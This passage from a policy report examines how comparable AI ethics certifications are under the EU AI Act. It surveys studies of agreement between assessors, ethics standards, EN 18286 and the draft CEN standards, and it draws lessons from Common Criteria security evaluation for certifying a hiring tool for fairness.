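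AI certifiers should agree more often than the ethics committees did on questions for which a standard sets a number. They may agree no more often on questions like opt-out consent, where the committees disagreed over a principle. In the feeding trial, no committee objected to the use of electronic patient records, and Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on opt-out consent in particular. For the hiring tool, the choice between comparing all applicants and comparing only qualified ones could divide assessors in the same way.

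### Studies of people who assess AI

Nobody seems to have published a study in which several independent assessors each carried out a full ethics assessment of the same working AI system. A few studies have compared judgements on parts of the task.

The largest study of agreement between assessors is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). It used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. Three people from a group of six with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply with a particular article of the AI Act) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate but too low for strong conclusions.

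Much of the disagreement came from two people. One tended to score 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 too high. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. A 1.5-point difference between assessors could decide the result for a company near the borderline. In the worst case, the experts gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5 for its risk management. Average disagreement was highest on the articles about data and about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so requirements that sound technical were no easier to judge.

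Real assessors would probably agree less than these experts, who all read the same short text about one article. A certifier has to decide which documents to request, which tests to run and whom to interview. But certifiers could ask the company to explain an unclear passage, and many would have more experience with AI than a law student.

Using AI as the assessor wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts, but o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54% of the excerpts. Two companies that assessed themselves with different models could get quite different verdicts.

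Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues came closer to real systems. Their five experts rated requirements and also read documentation for two open-source programs to decide how the AI Act would classify them. All five classified a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. For a program that analyses medical scans and predicts body characteristics, three chose high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one couldn't tell. The experts weren't lawyers, and they had already seen a software tool's answer, which may have influenced them. Still, those who chose "high-risk" and the one who chose "prohibited" disagreed about whether the program can be on the market at all.

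Other people who work with AI also find this classification difficult. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a large industrial company as they used an online guide to the AI Act's risk classes. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and the scope of the law, and clear explanations and examples helped. But the 11 people observed in the first phase each classified a different system, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

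People agree fairly well when they only have to sort the law's requirements. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 requirements for high-risk AI into three categories. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.69. They agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements where they had to identify risks specific to AI. The raters had similar professional backgrounds, so a group that included engineers, lawyers and people affected by AI might have agreed less.

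A stricter procedure could remove some of the disagreement. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, propose a security assessment in which an assessor uses a written guide to score each control from 0 to 3, and a program turns the scores into results by fixed rules. The same scores always produce the same results, but two assessors still have to agree on the scores. They may find it harder to score fair treatment of job applicants consistently, because it leaves less obvious evidence than security controls such as automatic vulnerability scans, which leave files that an assessor can look for.

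A convincing study of ethics assessment would have to include both sound systems and systems with known faults, and let each assessor collect its own evidence. Researchers could then tell whether the assessors agreed because they noticed the same problems or because they passed nearly everything.

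## What existing standards specify

Assessors agree more easily when a standard leaves them less to decide. For the hiring tool, a standard could set a procedure (test for bias before each release), a measure (divide the women's shortlisting rate by the men's) or a pass mark (the result must be at least 0.80). If it sets only a procedure, two assessors can agree that the company ran a test and still disagree about whether the tool should pass.

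### Standards written for ethics

CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA) 17145, *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), covers research and new technology, not just AI. It came out of SATORI, an EU-funded project on ethics assessment. A CWA needs only the consent of workshop participants, while national standards bodies vote on a full European standard. CEN normally keeps such agreements for no more than six years, so this one is past its intended life.

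Its first part describes how to set up and run an ethics committee, including who should sit on it and how to handle conflicts of interest. The second part describes an ethical impact assessment in six steps. For the hiring tool, they might look like this:

1. The company answers a short set of questions to decide whether the tool needs an assessment, and how large a one.
2. It plans the work and chooses the assessors and the people to consult.
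3. The assessors list what the tool could do to applicants, recruiters and others.
4. They judge how serious each effect is and where values conflict.
5. They recommend changes, and the company carries them out.
6. Someone reviews whether the assessors did the work properly and whether the company followed up.

The procedure is sensible, but step 4 contains no measure or pass mark. Two committees could follow all six steps and still disagree, much as British research ethics committees did over the trial with premature babies.

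VDE SPEC 90012 (2022) gets closer to a comparable result because it ends in a rating. VDE, Germany's association for electrical and information technology, developed it with companies such as Bosch and Siemens, the certifier TÜV SÜD and several research institutes. The standard builds on *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by the AI Ethics Impact Group. The method starts with a value, such as transparency, and names criteria a system must meet to respect it. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the system. Each possible answer, called an observable, corresponds to a level.

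The table shows how the method applies to transparency. The criteria and questions are adapted from the 2020 report, but the findings and levels for the hiring tool are invented.

| Criterion | Indicator | Observable | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the data | Is it documented where the data came from? | The company logs all its training data and keeps every version | A |
| Properties of the model | Did the company use the simplest model that works well enough? | It tried simpler models but chose a more complex one | C |
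| Accessibility | Who can get information about the data and the model? | Regulators and researchers can, but applicants can't | E |

The label proposed in 2020 gives each value a single letter from A to G, like a European energy label. If a tool has levels A, C and E for transparency, the assessor has to combine them into one letter. Using the worst level gives an E, while averaging them, with A as 1, C as 3 and E as 5, gives a C. Employers can compare two labels only if both assessors used the same rule.

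VDE sets no minimum rating, so the buyer or a regulator decides whether a tool rated E is good enough. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggested demanding higher ratings for uses that could do more harm or that people can't easily avoid.

The method works best for questions whose answers an assessor can look up, such as who has access to the documentation. It helps less with fairness, because an assessor may find that the company "tested for bias and corrected it" and assign a high level without deciding whether the company should have compared all applicants or only the qualified ones.

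The third scheme, IEEE CertifAIEd, leads to a certificate. IEEE, an international association of engineers, offers it for products and also certifies people as assessors. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first draws up a profile of the product, including whom it affects and how badly it could harm them. This profile determines which requirements apply. The company then supplies evidence, the assessor evaluates it, and a certifier decides whether to grant the certificate.

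Of the three, CertifAIEd is closest to what the hiring company's customers want, because it covers a particular product and involves an outsider. But its bias criteria mainly concern how the company identifies and manages bias, and they don't set one shortlisting ratio for every product. Assessors can also differ over the profile, since one who considers a lost job interview a serious harm will apply more requirements than one who considers it an inconvenience.

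A newer European standard, EN 18274:2026, covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body, lists it as published. A certifier could use the standard when hiring, which would help fill a gap in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. JTC 21, the committee behind EN 18274, is also drafting guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues.

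### The requests and the missed deadlines

None of those documents gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A standard does so only after the Commission has requested it and cited it in the Official Journal.

The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters began work on requirements that could change. They missed the deadline. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the drafters also missed.

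In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted a shortcut, which they described as exceptional and temporary. National members and others could still comment on a draft during the enquiry, but if the enquiry went well, the organisations would publish the standard without a formal vote. The drafters would then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If an equality body pointed out a weakness in the bias standard, companies could therefore rely on the weak version until the drafters finished a new one.

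The first standard, EN 18286, seems to have taken the longer route anyway. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026 and publication on 4 August. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus adds to the list of standards to be written. It directs the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together, which would be useful to the maker of the stroke-detection software. According to the preamble, the drafters should base these on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, but the AI Act has only one, EN 18286.

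### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, the subject of Article 17 of the AI Act. It applies to organisations of any size in any sector. The October 2025 draft describes quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Many of its clauses correspond closely to points in Article 17.

| Article 17 requires | Clause in the October 2025 draft | What the hiring company might do |
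| --- | --- | --- |
| A strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 | Write down which assessment procedure it follows and how it handles changes to the tool |
| Defined responsibilities | 5.3 | Name a manager who can stop a release |
| Tests and validation | 8.4 | Test every retrained version before customers get it |
| Data management | 8.5 | Record where its CVs came from and how it labelled them |
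| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Collect shortlisting rates from employers |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | Decide who informs the authority, and how quickly |

The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability, which the Act's requirements for high-risk systems mostly leave out. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. The hiring company could use it to ask job applicants what worries them about the tool. But the annex is "informative", which in a standard means it is guidance, so it doesn't require companies to consult anyone.

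Two companies can also follow the standard with very different amounts of paperwork. The Omnibus keeps the rule that quality management should be proportionate to a provider's size, and it extends a simplified system to all small and medium-sized companies. It still requires every provider to work rigorously enough for its systems to comply, and the assessor has to decide how much rigour that means for a company with 15 employees.

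CEN-CENELEC reported the view that EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". This improves on the wording of Article 17 alone, because an assessor can check whether the company tested a version before release and whether the responsible manager signed. However, the standard does not set a measure or pass mark for fairness, so an assessor who has verified every procedure still needs to get these from another source.

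### Whether Article 40 gives EN 18286 a presumption

For high-risk systems, the presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) of the AI Act covers "the requirements set out in Section 2". These are in Articles 8 to 15 and concern the system itself, including its data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The quality management requirement is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. On a literal reading, a company that follows EN 18286 therefore gets no presumption that its quality management complies with Article 17, even though the Commission cited the standard.

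The wording of the provision further supports the literal reading because the presumption applies to high-risk AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas a quality management system belongs to a company. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request also connects the presumption with Articles 9 to 15.

The Omnibus makes the wider reading more plausible. Its new paragraph in Article 40(2) refers to "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3. Legislators evidently assumed that a standard could create a presumption for Section 3, but they didn't change Article 40(1) to match. A court might well accept the wider reading, because the Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 would otherwise have little legal effect. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC expects companies to use the standard to show conformity with Article 17 in particular.

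The difference is modest in practice, because even without a presumption the hiring company can cite a standard that the Commission requested and reviewed. On either reading, EN 18286 creates no presumption that the tool's training data are good enough or that its rankings are fair.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and may wonder whether they also need EN 18286. The two standards have different aims, but they overlap enough that the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes an annex matching their clauses.

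| | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | EN 18286 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended for | Organisations that provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, especially high-risk ones |
| Main aim | Managing AI responsibly, in line with the organisation's own policy and objectives | Meeting the AI Act's requirements for providers |
| What the organisation can leave out | Any of the 38 controls in an annex, if it justifies doing so | Nothing that the law requires of it |
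| Effects on people | It must assess effects on individuals, groups and society | It must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Cited under the AI Act | No | Yes |

EN 18286 is stricter about the law, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers more of what people usually mean by ethics, because it includes effects on society beyond health, safety and rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask whether the hiring company had considered that its tool might leave recruiters less able to judge candidates. But the company sets its own objectives, so it could answer that it had considered and accepted this risk.

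Neither certificate shows that the hiring tool is fair. Suppose the company sells 12 AI products and the auditor examines the files of three, so the hiring tool has a one in four chance of being included. If it is, the auditor finds a rule that women's shortlisting rate must be at least 65% of men's, a test result of 70% and a manager's approval. The company followed its own procedure, so the auditor has good reason to issue the certificate, even though the tool would fail the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%.

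An EN 18286 auditor could go further than most ISO/IEC 42001 auditors would need to, and ask how the company knows that a limit of 65% satisfies the Act. But the Act sets no limit of its own, so the auditor would have to judge the company's reasoning.

For now, EN 18286 changes much more for compliance departments than for job applicants, although CEN-CENELEC write in their announcement that it "changes everything".

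### The drafts still in progress

The standards for AI systems themselves are unfinished. Where a draft's contents are not yet public, the entry in the last column of the table is based on the draft's title.

| Draft | Subject | Status in 2026 | What it sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft from May | A procedure; each provider sets its own pass mark |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry since 28 May | A procedure, with some minimum contents for logs |
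| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development | Probably a procedure |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development | Probably a procedure |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development | Procedures and measures; a pass mark is uncertain |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development | Probably procedures, perhaps with measures |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development | Probably a procedure for assessors |

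#### Risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, adapts a method from product safety. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as training data with few successful women. Women are exposed to it when an employer relies on the resulting ranking of applicants, and the harm occurs when a qualified woman is not offered an interview because of it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person never finds out, which matters in hiring because rejected applicants rarely find out.

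The provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It then reduces the risks, tests the system and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how often a hiring tool passes over a qualified woman, but there is no obvious unit for measuring how bad that is.

The provider decides what is acceptable. The draft requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies develop hiring tools that both shortlist women at 70% of the men's rate. Both companies may have followed the draft correctly, even if one set its minimum at 80% and has to improve its tool while the other set it at 65% and can start selling.

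The provider can't choose a number freely, because it has to take the state of the art into account. The draft also has annexes on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and on the evidence behind those criteria. An assessor could use these annexes to reject the 65% limit as badly justified, but they are only informative, so a second assessor could accept the same limit.

Drafters had a respectable precedent for this approach in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. That works reasonably well for the stroke-detection software, partly because assessors can compare the results with clinical studies. Assessors of hiring tools have less evidence for such comparisons.

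#### Logging and the other trustworthiness standards

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the enquiry draft of prEN 18229-1, requires a system to record events automatically. The provider decides how traceable its system must be based on the harm it could cause. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause. It is debatable whether a missed job interview counts as irreversible harm. A provider that thinks the applicant can apply elsewhere might delete its logs long before she has enough evidence to complain.

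The rules for face recognition are more definite. They require a log to record the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results. Two assessors should have little trouble agreeing on whether a log contains all four.

In the draft, traceability means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs whether the system, as it ran, conformed to the version placed on the market. An authority could therefore use good logs to find out whether a company had shown its auditor a different version from the one it sells.

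In Portail Qualité's 2025 overview, part 1 of the trustworthiness standard covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In the 2026 overview, part 1 covers only logging, and transparency and human oversight are parts 2 and 3. It no longer lists a part on accuracy and robustness, although separate projects on computer vision and language processing may cover some of that material. The risk management draft from May 2026 still refers to part 1 by its old title. Such mismatches are easy to fix, but they show how hard it is to keep interdependent standards consistent while all of them are changing.

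#### Bias and data

The most important draft for the hiring tool is prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. The title suggests that it will contain measures, which alone would improve on the risk management draft. An existing international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes several fairness measures, including equal selection rates and equal opportunity, but does not specify which to use. A later international specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), describes ways of reducing unwanted bias. If the European standard also lists measures without specifying which to use, the hiring company could choose equal opportunity and pass, and an assessor who preferred equal selection rates would have no basis for objecting.

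A pass mark for bias would be harder to agree on, since the Commission doesn't want drafters to interpret the law.

The title of prEN 18284 refers to both the quality and the governance of data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series gives examples of data quality measures and covers how representative a dataset is. Suppose women make up 84% of applicants for nursing jobs in Spain but only 60% of the people in a hiring tool's training data. Two assessors who use the same measure will both find a gap of 24 percentage points, but they may disagree about whether the tool is suitable for nursing applicants in Spain, since a model can sometimes rank a group well from a modest number of examples.

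#### Conformity assessment

The title of prEN 18285 describes it as a "framework" for assessing conformity. It could make assessments much more comparable without setting any ethical thresholds, for example by specifying which documents every assessor must read and which tests they must repeat. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a catalogue of the committee's work, describes a related document limited to the assessment process and its gaps. ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42007 for people who want to design their own certification schemes for AI. If its guidance is as high-level as the title suggests, two schemes could follow it and test quite different things.

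#### When the drafts might be ready

CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, about six months before the hiring tool has to meet the Act's requirements on 2 December 2027. The Commission took ten weeks after publication to cite EN 18286. If it takes as long to cite the logging standard, a four-month delay in publication would leave companies without a cited standard when the requirements apply. The drafters have already missed the Commission's deadlines by more than four months, and the standards on transparency and human oversight are further behind than the one on logging.

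## What harmonised standards would still need to specify

If the missing AI standards are published on time but set only procedures, two assessors could follow them correctly and still reach different results for the same hiring tool. Governments faced a similar problem with IT security, and for about 25 years they have been building a system in which laboratories in Spain and Sweden should reach the same result for the same firewall.

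### How the Common Criteria make results comparable

The system is called the Common Criteria, after the international standard behind it (ISO/IEC 15408). Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a study by a former evaluator, describes how an evaluation works:

1. A "protection profile" lists the security requirements for a whole category of products, such as firewalls.
2. The vendor writes a "security target", which states what part of the product it wants evaluated and which requirements that part meets.
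3. An accredited laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's own manual, then tests it. A shared methodology (ISO/IEC 18045) breaks the work into steps that every evaluator has to carry out and document.
4. A national certification scheme reviews the laboratory's work before a certificate is issued.

Suppose a vendor claims that its firewall supports twelve encryption methods. The evaluator tries each one and finds that the firewall accepts only nine. Any competent laboratory would find the same, because the claim and the test are both exact.

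A vendor can also write a security target without using a profile. Two firewalls may then be certified against quite different requirements, much as two hiring companies could choose different measures of fairness. The American scheme prevents this by requiring "exact conformance", under which every product in a category is certified against exactly the requirements in the same profile.

More than thirty countries now belong to the CCRA, an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates. In September 2012 its members agreed to develop shared profiles, which they expected to help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement*. Two countries objected to a plan to recognise certificates not based on these profiles only up to the second of seven assurance levels, but the limit survived in the 2014 agreement,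 according to the testing laboratory CCLab. Governments therefore trust foreign laboratories most where they have agreed beforehand on what to test.

The assurance levels describe how thoroughly someone examined the product. A higher level doesn't mean that the product has more security features.

The EU has had its own version, the EUCC, since February 2025. It is voluntary and builds on a framework that 17 member states already used, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Vendors can't assess themselves. There are two levels, "substantial" and "high", and the supervision is stricter than anything in the AI Act:

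- Before a laboratory may work at the "high" level, the national authority interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation.
- At least every five years, experts from certifiers in other member states examine each certifier that works at this level, including at least two of its product evaluations.
- National authorities check at least 4% of certificates every year.

A weakness of the yearly checks is that the certifier that issued the certificate also carries out the extra review, with help from the laboratory that did the original tests. A certifier that reviews its own work has less reason to find a mistake, although the authority can also investigate by itself. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers with no stake in the first result repeated the pollution readings.

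### What the evaluations cost and miss

According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. An older University of Texas at Austin lecture, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, puts the cost at $100,000–170,000 for the second level and $300,000–750,000 for the fourth. The European Commission's model AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so even a low-level evaluation of this kind could cost nearly as much as building the hiring tool.

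Evaluators do find problems. Officials of the American scheme told the GAO, Congress's audit office, that each evaluation led to an average of two to three fixes (*Information Assurance*, 2006). But a vendor could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. Ten of 18 government agencies complained that the certified products weren't the latest versions. Nobody had measured whether the scheme worked, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors.

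Janovsky and colleagues later compared 5,356 certificates with a public database of security flaws. Of the flaws they matched to certified products, 59% became public after certification. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28), but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). These are only correlations, and they leave out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to that database.

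A shared method also doesn't guarantee a correct result. In 2024 researchers showed that with physical access to a widely used security token, they could copy its secret key. The flaw was in a software library from the chip maker Infineon, and evaluators had missed it for 14 years through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security needed new software and a new certificate, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

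Evaluators do run the products at the lower levels, but critics have long complained that these levels are mostly about documents. "You are testing the paperwork," the security expert Alan Paller said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). That is an exaggeration, but Patel finds that evaluators test most thoroughly where testing is easy. For example, they can easily check how a device accepts a connection because they control the other end, but they may have to improvise tools to check how it starts one. The certificate doesn't show how thoroughly each function was tested. Similarly, an AI assessor could test for sex discrimination with thousands of invented names, barely test for disability discrimination, and issue one certificate for "fairness".

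### What ethics doesn't have

No protection profile exists for hiring tools, and assessors have no shared step-by-step methodology for testing them for fairness. Security evaluators also have a common scale for rating the attackers a product should resist, based on factors such as skill, time and equipment, but fairness assessors have no comparable scale for rating how bad it is to miss a job interview.

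The two fields also differ in who is harmed. Governments write security profiles for products they plan to buy, so they want the requirements to be good. An employer buys a hiring tool, but the applicants bear most of the harm. A standard for ethics therefore needs a way to involve people who aren't customers, which the Common Criteria never needed in the same way.

Much of the rest could be copied. A standard would have to settle the eleven items below before two assessors' certificates could mean the same thing.

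### The object and its intended use

A certificate can be accurate without covering the part of the system that causes harm. Patel describes vendors who draw the boundary of an evaluation too narrowly, and others who assign a security function to the customer. If the vendor declares that the customer's directory will check passwords, nobody evaluates password checking. A hiring company could similarly leave fairness out of an evaluation by assuming that recruiters will correct a biased ranking.

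The standard should require the company to list every component between the application and the shortlist, including the part that reads CVs, and to give evidence for any assumption about recruiters. The AI Act requires the technical documentation to identify the system's version and describe how the system interacts with other software. A voluntary certificate can cover whatever the company and certifier agree on.

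The European Commission is stricter about security products. Under the EUCC, the certificate or its report must state whether the certification covers the whole product. The vendor must sell a product "strictly identical" to the certified one and keep a specimen for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. A hiring company could likewise store an exact copy of the model, code and settings.

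Many hiring tools run on another company's language model. In a similar situation with smart cards, the EUCC has the laboratory that evaluated the chip share relevant information with the one that evaluates the finished card. The AI Act requires model developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but it has no similar arrangement for sharing an assessor's findings.

The intended use needs the same precision. Otherwise a tool tested on office workers in Germany could carry the same certificate when a hospital uses it to rank nurses in Spain. The AI Act requires a stated purpose and data suited to the people on whom the system will be used, but it doesn't list the groups to test. EU employment law would be a sensible starting point, since it prohibits discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.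 Companies rarely know their applicants' religion or sexual orientation and have good reasons not to ask. The report should list those groups as "not tested" so that readers don't assume the system passed.

### Measures, samples and pass marks

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the measures so that companies can't pick flattering ones, but two auditors could still choose different measures. A better rule would set a fixed core of measures that neither the company nor the assessor can drop, and let the assessor add others.

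For hiring, the core could compare groups on three measures: the selection rate among all applicants, the selection rate among qualified applicants, and the share of selected applicants who were qualified. The assessor would calculate all three for each type of position, because pooled figures can hide opposite biases at different employers. It would also have to state who decided which applicants were qualified, since a biased manager may have made that decision. The AI Act requires providers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but lets providers choose both. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, may narrow the choice of measures.

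A standard that specifies the measure but not the sample size would let many biased tools through. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run, a true ratio of 0.75, and the assessor passes any tool with a measured ratio of at least 0.80. The table gives the approximate chance that it passes by luck. The last column applies if the company runs five tests on different applicants and submits only the best result.

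| Applicants in each group | One test | Best of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 55% |
| 3,500 | 3% | 12% |

The standard needs to set a minimum sample, require a margin of error for every result, and make the company register each test before running it. EN 18286 sets no sample size for bias tests. Small employers will often have too few applicants to meet a minimum. Their result should then be "not enough data", which is more informative than a pass based on 40 people.

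The pass mark is the hardest item. If each company sets its own, one company can reject a tool that another sells. EU discrimination law prohibits an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. The law sets no numerical threshold, and courts decide case by case. A pass mark in a standard would therefore not settle whether an employer broke the law. For example, one employer could still break the law by using a tool with a ratio of 0.81, and another might be able to justify using a tool with a ratio of 0.75.

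Until a public authority sets a pass mark, the standard should require the company to publish the core results, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed, and the certificate should confirm only that the figures are correct.

### Access, competence and consultation

Standards would need to set a minimum level of access for assessors, because otherwise a superficial assessment can lead to the same certificate as a thorough one. The AI Act gives notified bodies a right of access, but the hiring-tool company doesn't need to use a notified body. Under the EUCC, the vendor must provide everything the evaluation requires, including source code where necessary. An assessor of a hiring tool should at least be able to run the exact version being assessed on applications that the company hasn't seen, examine the training data and get employers' results for each type of position. The assessor would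 need the model's parameters only if the test results raised a question that it couldn't answer otherwise.

Assessors need expertise to make use of their access, but neither the AI Act nor the existing standards for certifiers expressly require expertise in discrimination. The standard could require each assessment team to include at least one person who knows discrimination law and one who can calculate a margin of error. The EUCC's pilot evaluation is also worth copying, because an accreditor learns more by watching an assessor examine a real hiring tool than by reading its staff's CVs.

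Even a skilled team will mostly test for harms it has already thought of. An applicant who stutters might point out that a video interview tool treats pauses as uncertainty, and a blind applicant might find that the timed test doesn't work with a screen reader. EN 18286 describes how to consult affected people, but only in an annex that companies can ignore. The standard should make consultation compulsory for the hiring tool. It should also require the company to answer every concern in writing, stating whether it tested for the problem and what it found, so that holding one meeting and filing the minutes would not be enough.

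It is less clear whom to consult. Trade unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, and rejected applicants have no organisation of their own. Equality bodies and disability organisations could represent some of them, if somebody pays for their time.

### Reports and reassessment

Patel argues that an evaluator learns far more than a certificate can convey, and that buyers rarely open the documents that contain the details. Under the EUCC, every certificate comes with a public report covering the exact product version and settings, the assumptions about how customers will use the product, and the tests. Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to follow a standard structure too, with scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The AI Act regulates what a notified body's certificate contains but doesn't require a public report on the tests behind it.

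Since few buyers read long reports, the hiring tool's certificate should show the core results, the number of applicants tested, the version and the date. Employers could then compare tools without opening an annex.

The standards would also need to specify clearly when a certificate stops being valid. These rules should prevent a certificate from describing an outdated version of the model, without requiring the company to pay for a full examination after every retraining.

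Under the EUCC, the vendor analyses the effect of a change, and the certifier decides whether it is minor or major. After a minor change, the old certificate stands, with a short public report. After a major change, the laboratory evaluates the product again but reuses the earlier results that still apply. Vendors can also get a procedure for security patches approved in advance, and then have five working days to report each patch or submit it for review.

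The European Commission (2025) has since clarified which changes can count as minor. For example, a change to the vendor's development environment may count as minor if it doesn't affect the existing safeguards. ENISA also publishes guidelines with practical examples. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and a similar list of examples would help most in showing what counts as one.

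Retraining is harder to classify than a patch, because a small change in the data can reorder many applicants. A standard could classify it by its measured effect. The company would rerun the core tests after each retraining and call in the assessor if any group's ratio moved by more than an agreed amount. Brundage and colleagues also propose reviews after events such as a serious incident. For a hiring tool, these events could include its first use in a new country or profession. The certificate should also have an expiry date, because applicants change even when the software doesn't. EUCC certificates normally last at most five years, which seems long for software that companies retrain every month.

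### Giving several assessors the same system

An accreditor can check all of the above and still not know whether two assessors would reach the same verdict. The only direct way to find out is to have both assess the same system. Laboratories in other fields routinely do this, and call it proficiency testing. The GAO reported that American laboratories had to take part in such tests to become accredited for Common Criteria work. The Common Criteria portal also lists a procedure for "shadow certifications", in which experts from other countries follow a certification as it happens.

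Accreditors already have categories for the organisations that would be needed. CEN-CENELEC mention accreditation for providers of proficiency tests and for producers of reference materials, which are samples with known properties, such as blood with a known sugar level. For AI, the reference material would be a hiring tool in which the test organiser had planted faults.

Eight assessors could each receive a copy of the tool and its records, and question people playing the company's staff. Each would decide what to request and test. The organiser would then publish how many planted faults each assessor found, how many nonexistent faults it reported, and how often the assessors agreed.

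The test also has to include enough planted faults. With five, an assessor who finds only half of faults on average still has a 19% chance of finding at least four. With 20, the same assessor has less than a 1% chance of finding at least 16. At the fee Renda and colleagues estimated for a full examination, one round with eight assessors would cost about €146,000, plus the cost of building the tool. The organiser would also have to change the faults after each round, or assessors would learn where to look.

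The AI Act doesn't require tests of this kind. Together with minimum access, they may be the most useful addition, because they would also show which other items are still too vague.

### The objection that tight rules invite gaming

Some evaluators dislike this much detail. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post by the testing laboratory atsec, objected to protection profiles so specific that evaluators would only carry out instructions. It argued that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". atsec has an interest in keeping evaluations open-ended because it sells expert judgement, but a checklist still cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of.

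Companies can also learn to pass a fixed test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A hiring company could train its tool on the standard's published test applications. It could also improve the selection-rate ratio by adding unqualified women to the shortlist at random, which wouldn't help any qualified woman. And tests go out of date, so one written for software that scores CVs may be useless for an AI agent that interviews people.

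The best reply is to keep the procedure and the reporting fixed while updating the tests. The EUCC works roughly this way. Its regulation sets out who evaluates a product and what the report contains, while separate, versioned documents describe the test methods. The rules from the start of 2025 referred to version 1.2 of the document on rating attacks against smart cards, and ENISA lists a version 2 adopted in December of that year.

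Even this may be too slow for AI. A new version becomes binding only when the Commission amends the regulation, which it did in December 2024 and again a year later. Certifiers can still use the previous edition of the Common Criteria until the end of 2027, so for a while buyers will have to compare certificates from two editions.

A standard for hiring tools could avoid part of the delay by describing how to draw the test applications without publishing them. A public body could then prepare a new secret set for every assessment without an amendment to the standard. The core measures would rarely change, so employers could compare results over several years. Reporting several measures together makes crude tricks harder. For example, selecting unqualified women at random would lower the share of selected women who are qualified. The standard could also reserve some of the assessor's time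 for tests the assessor chooses, and require the report to list their results separately from the core results.

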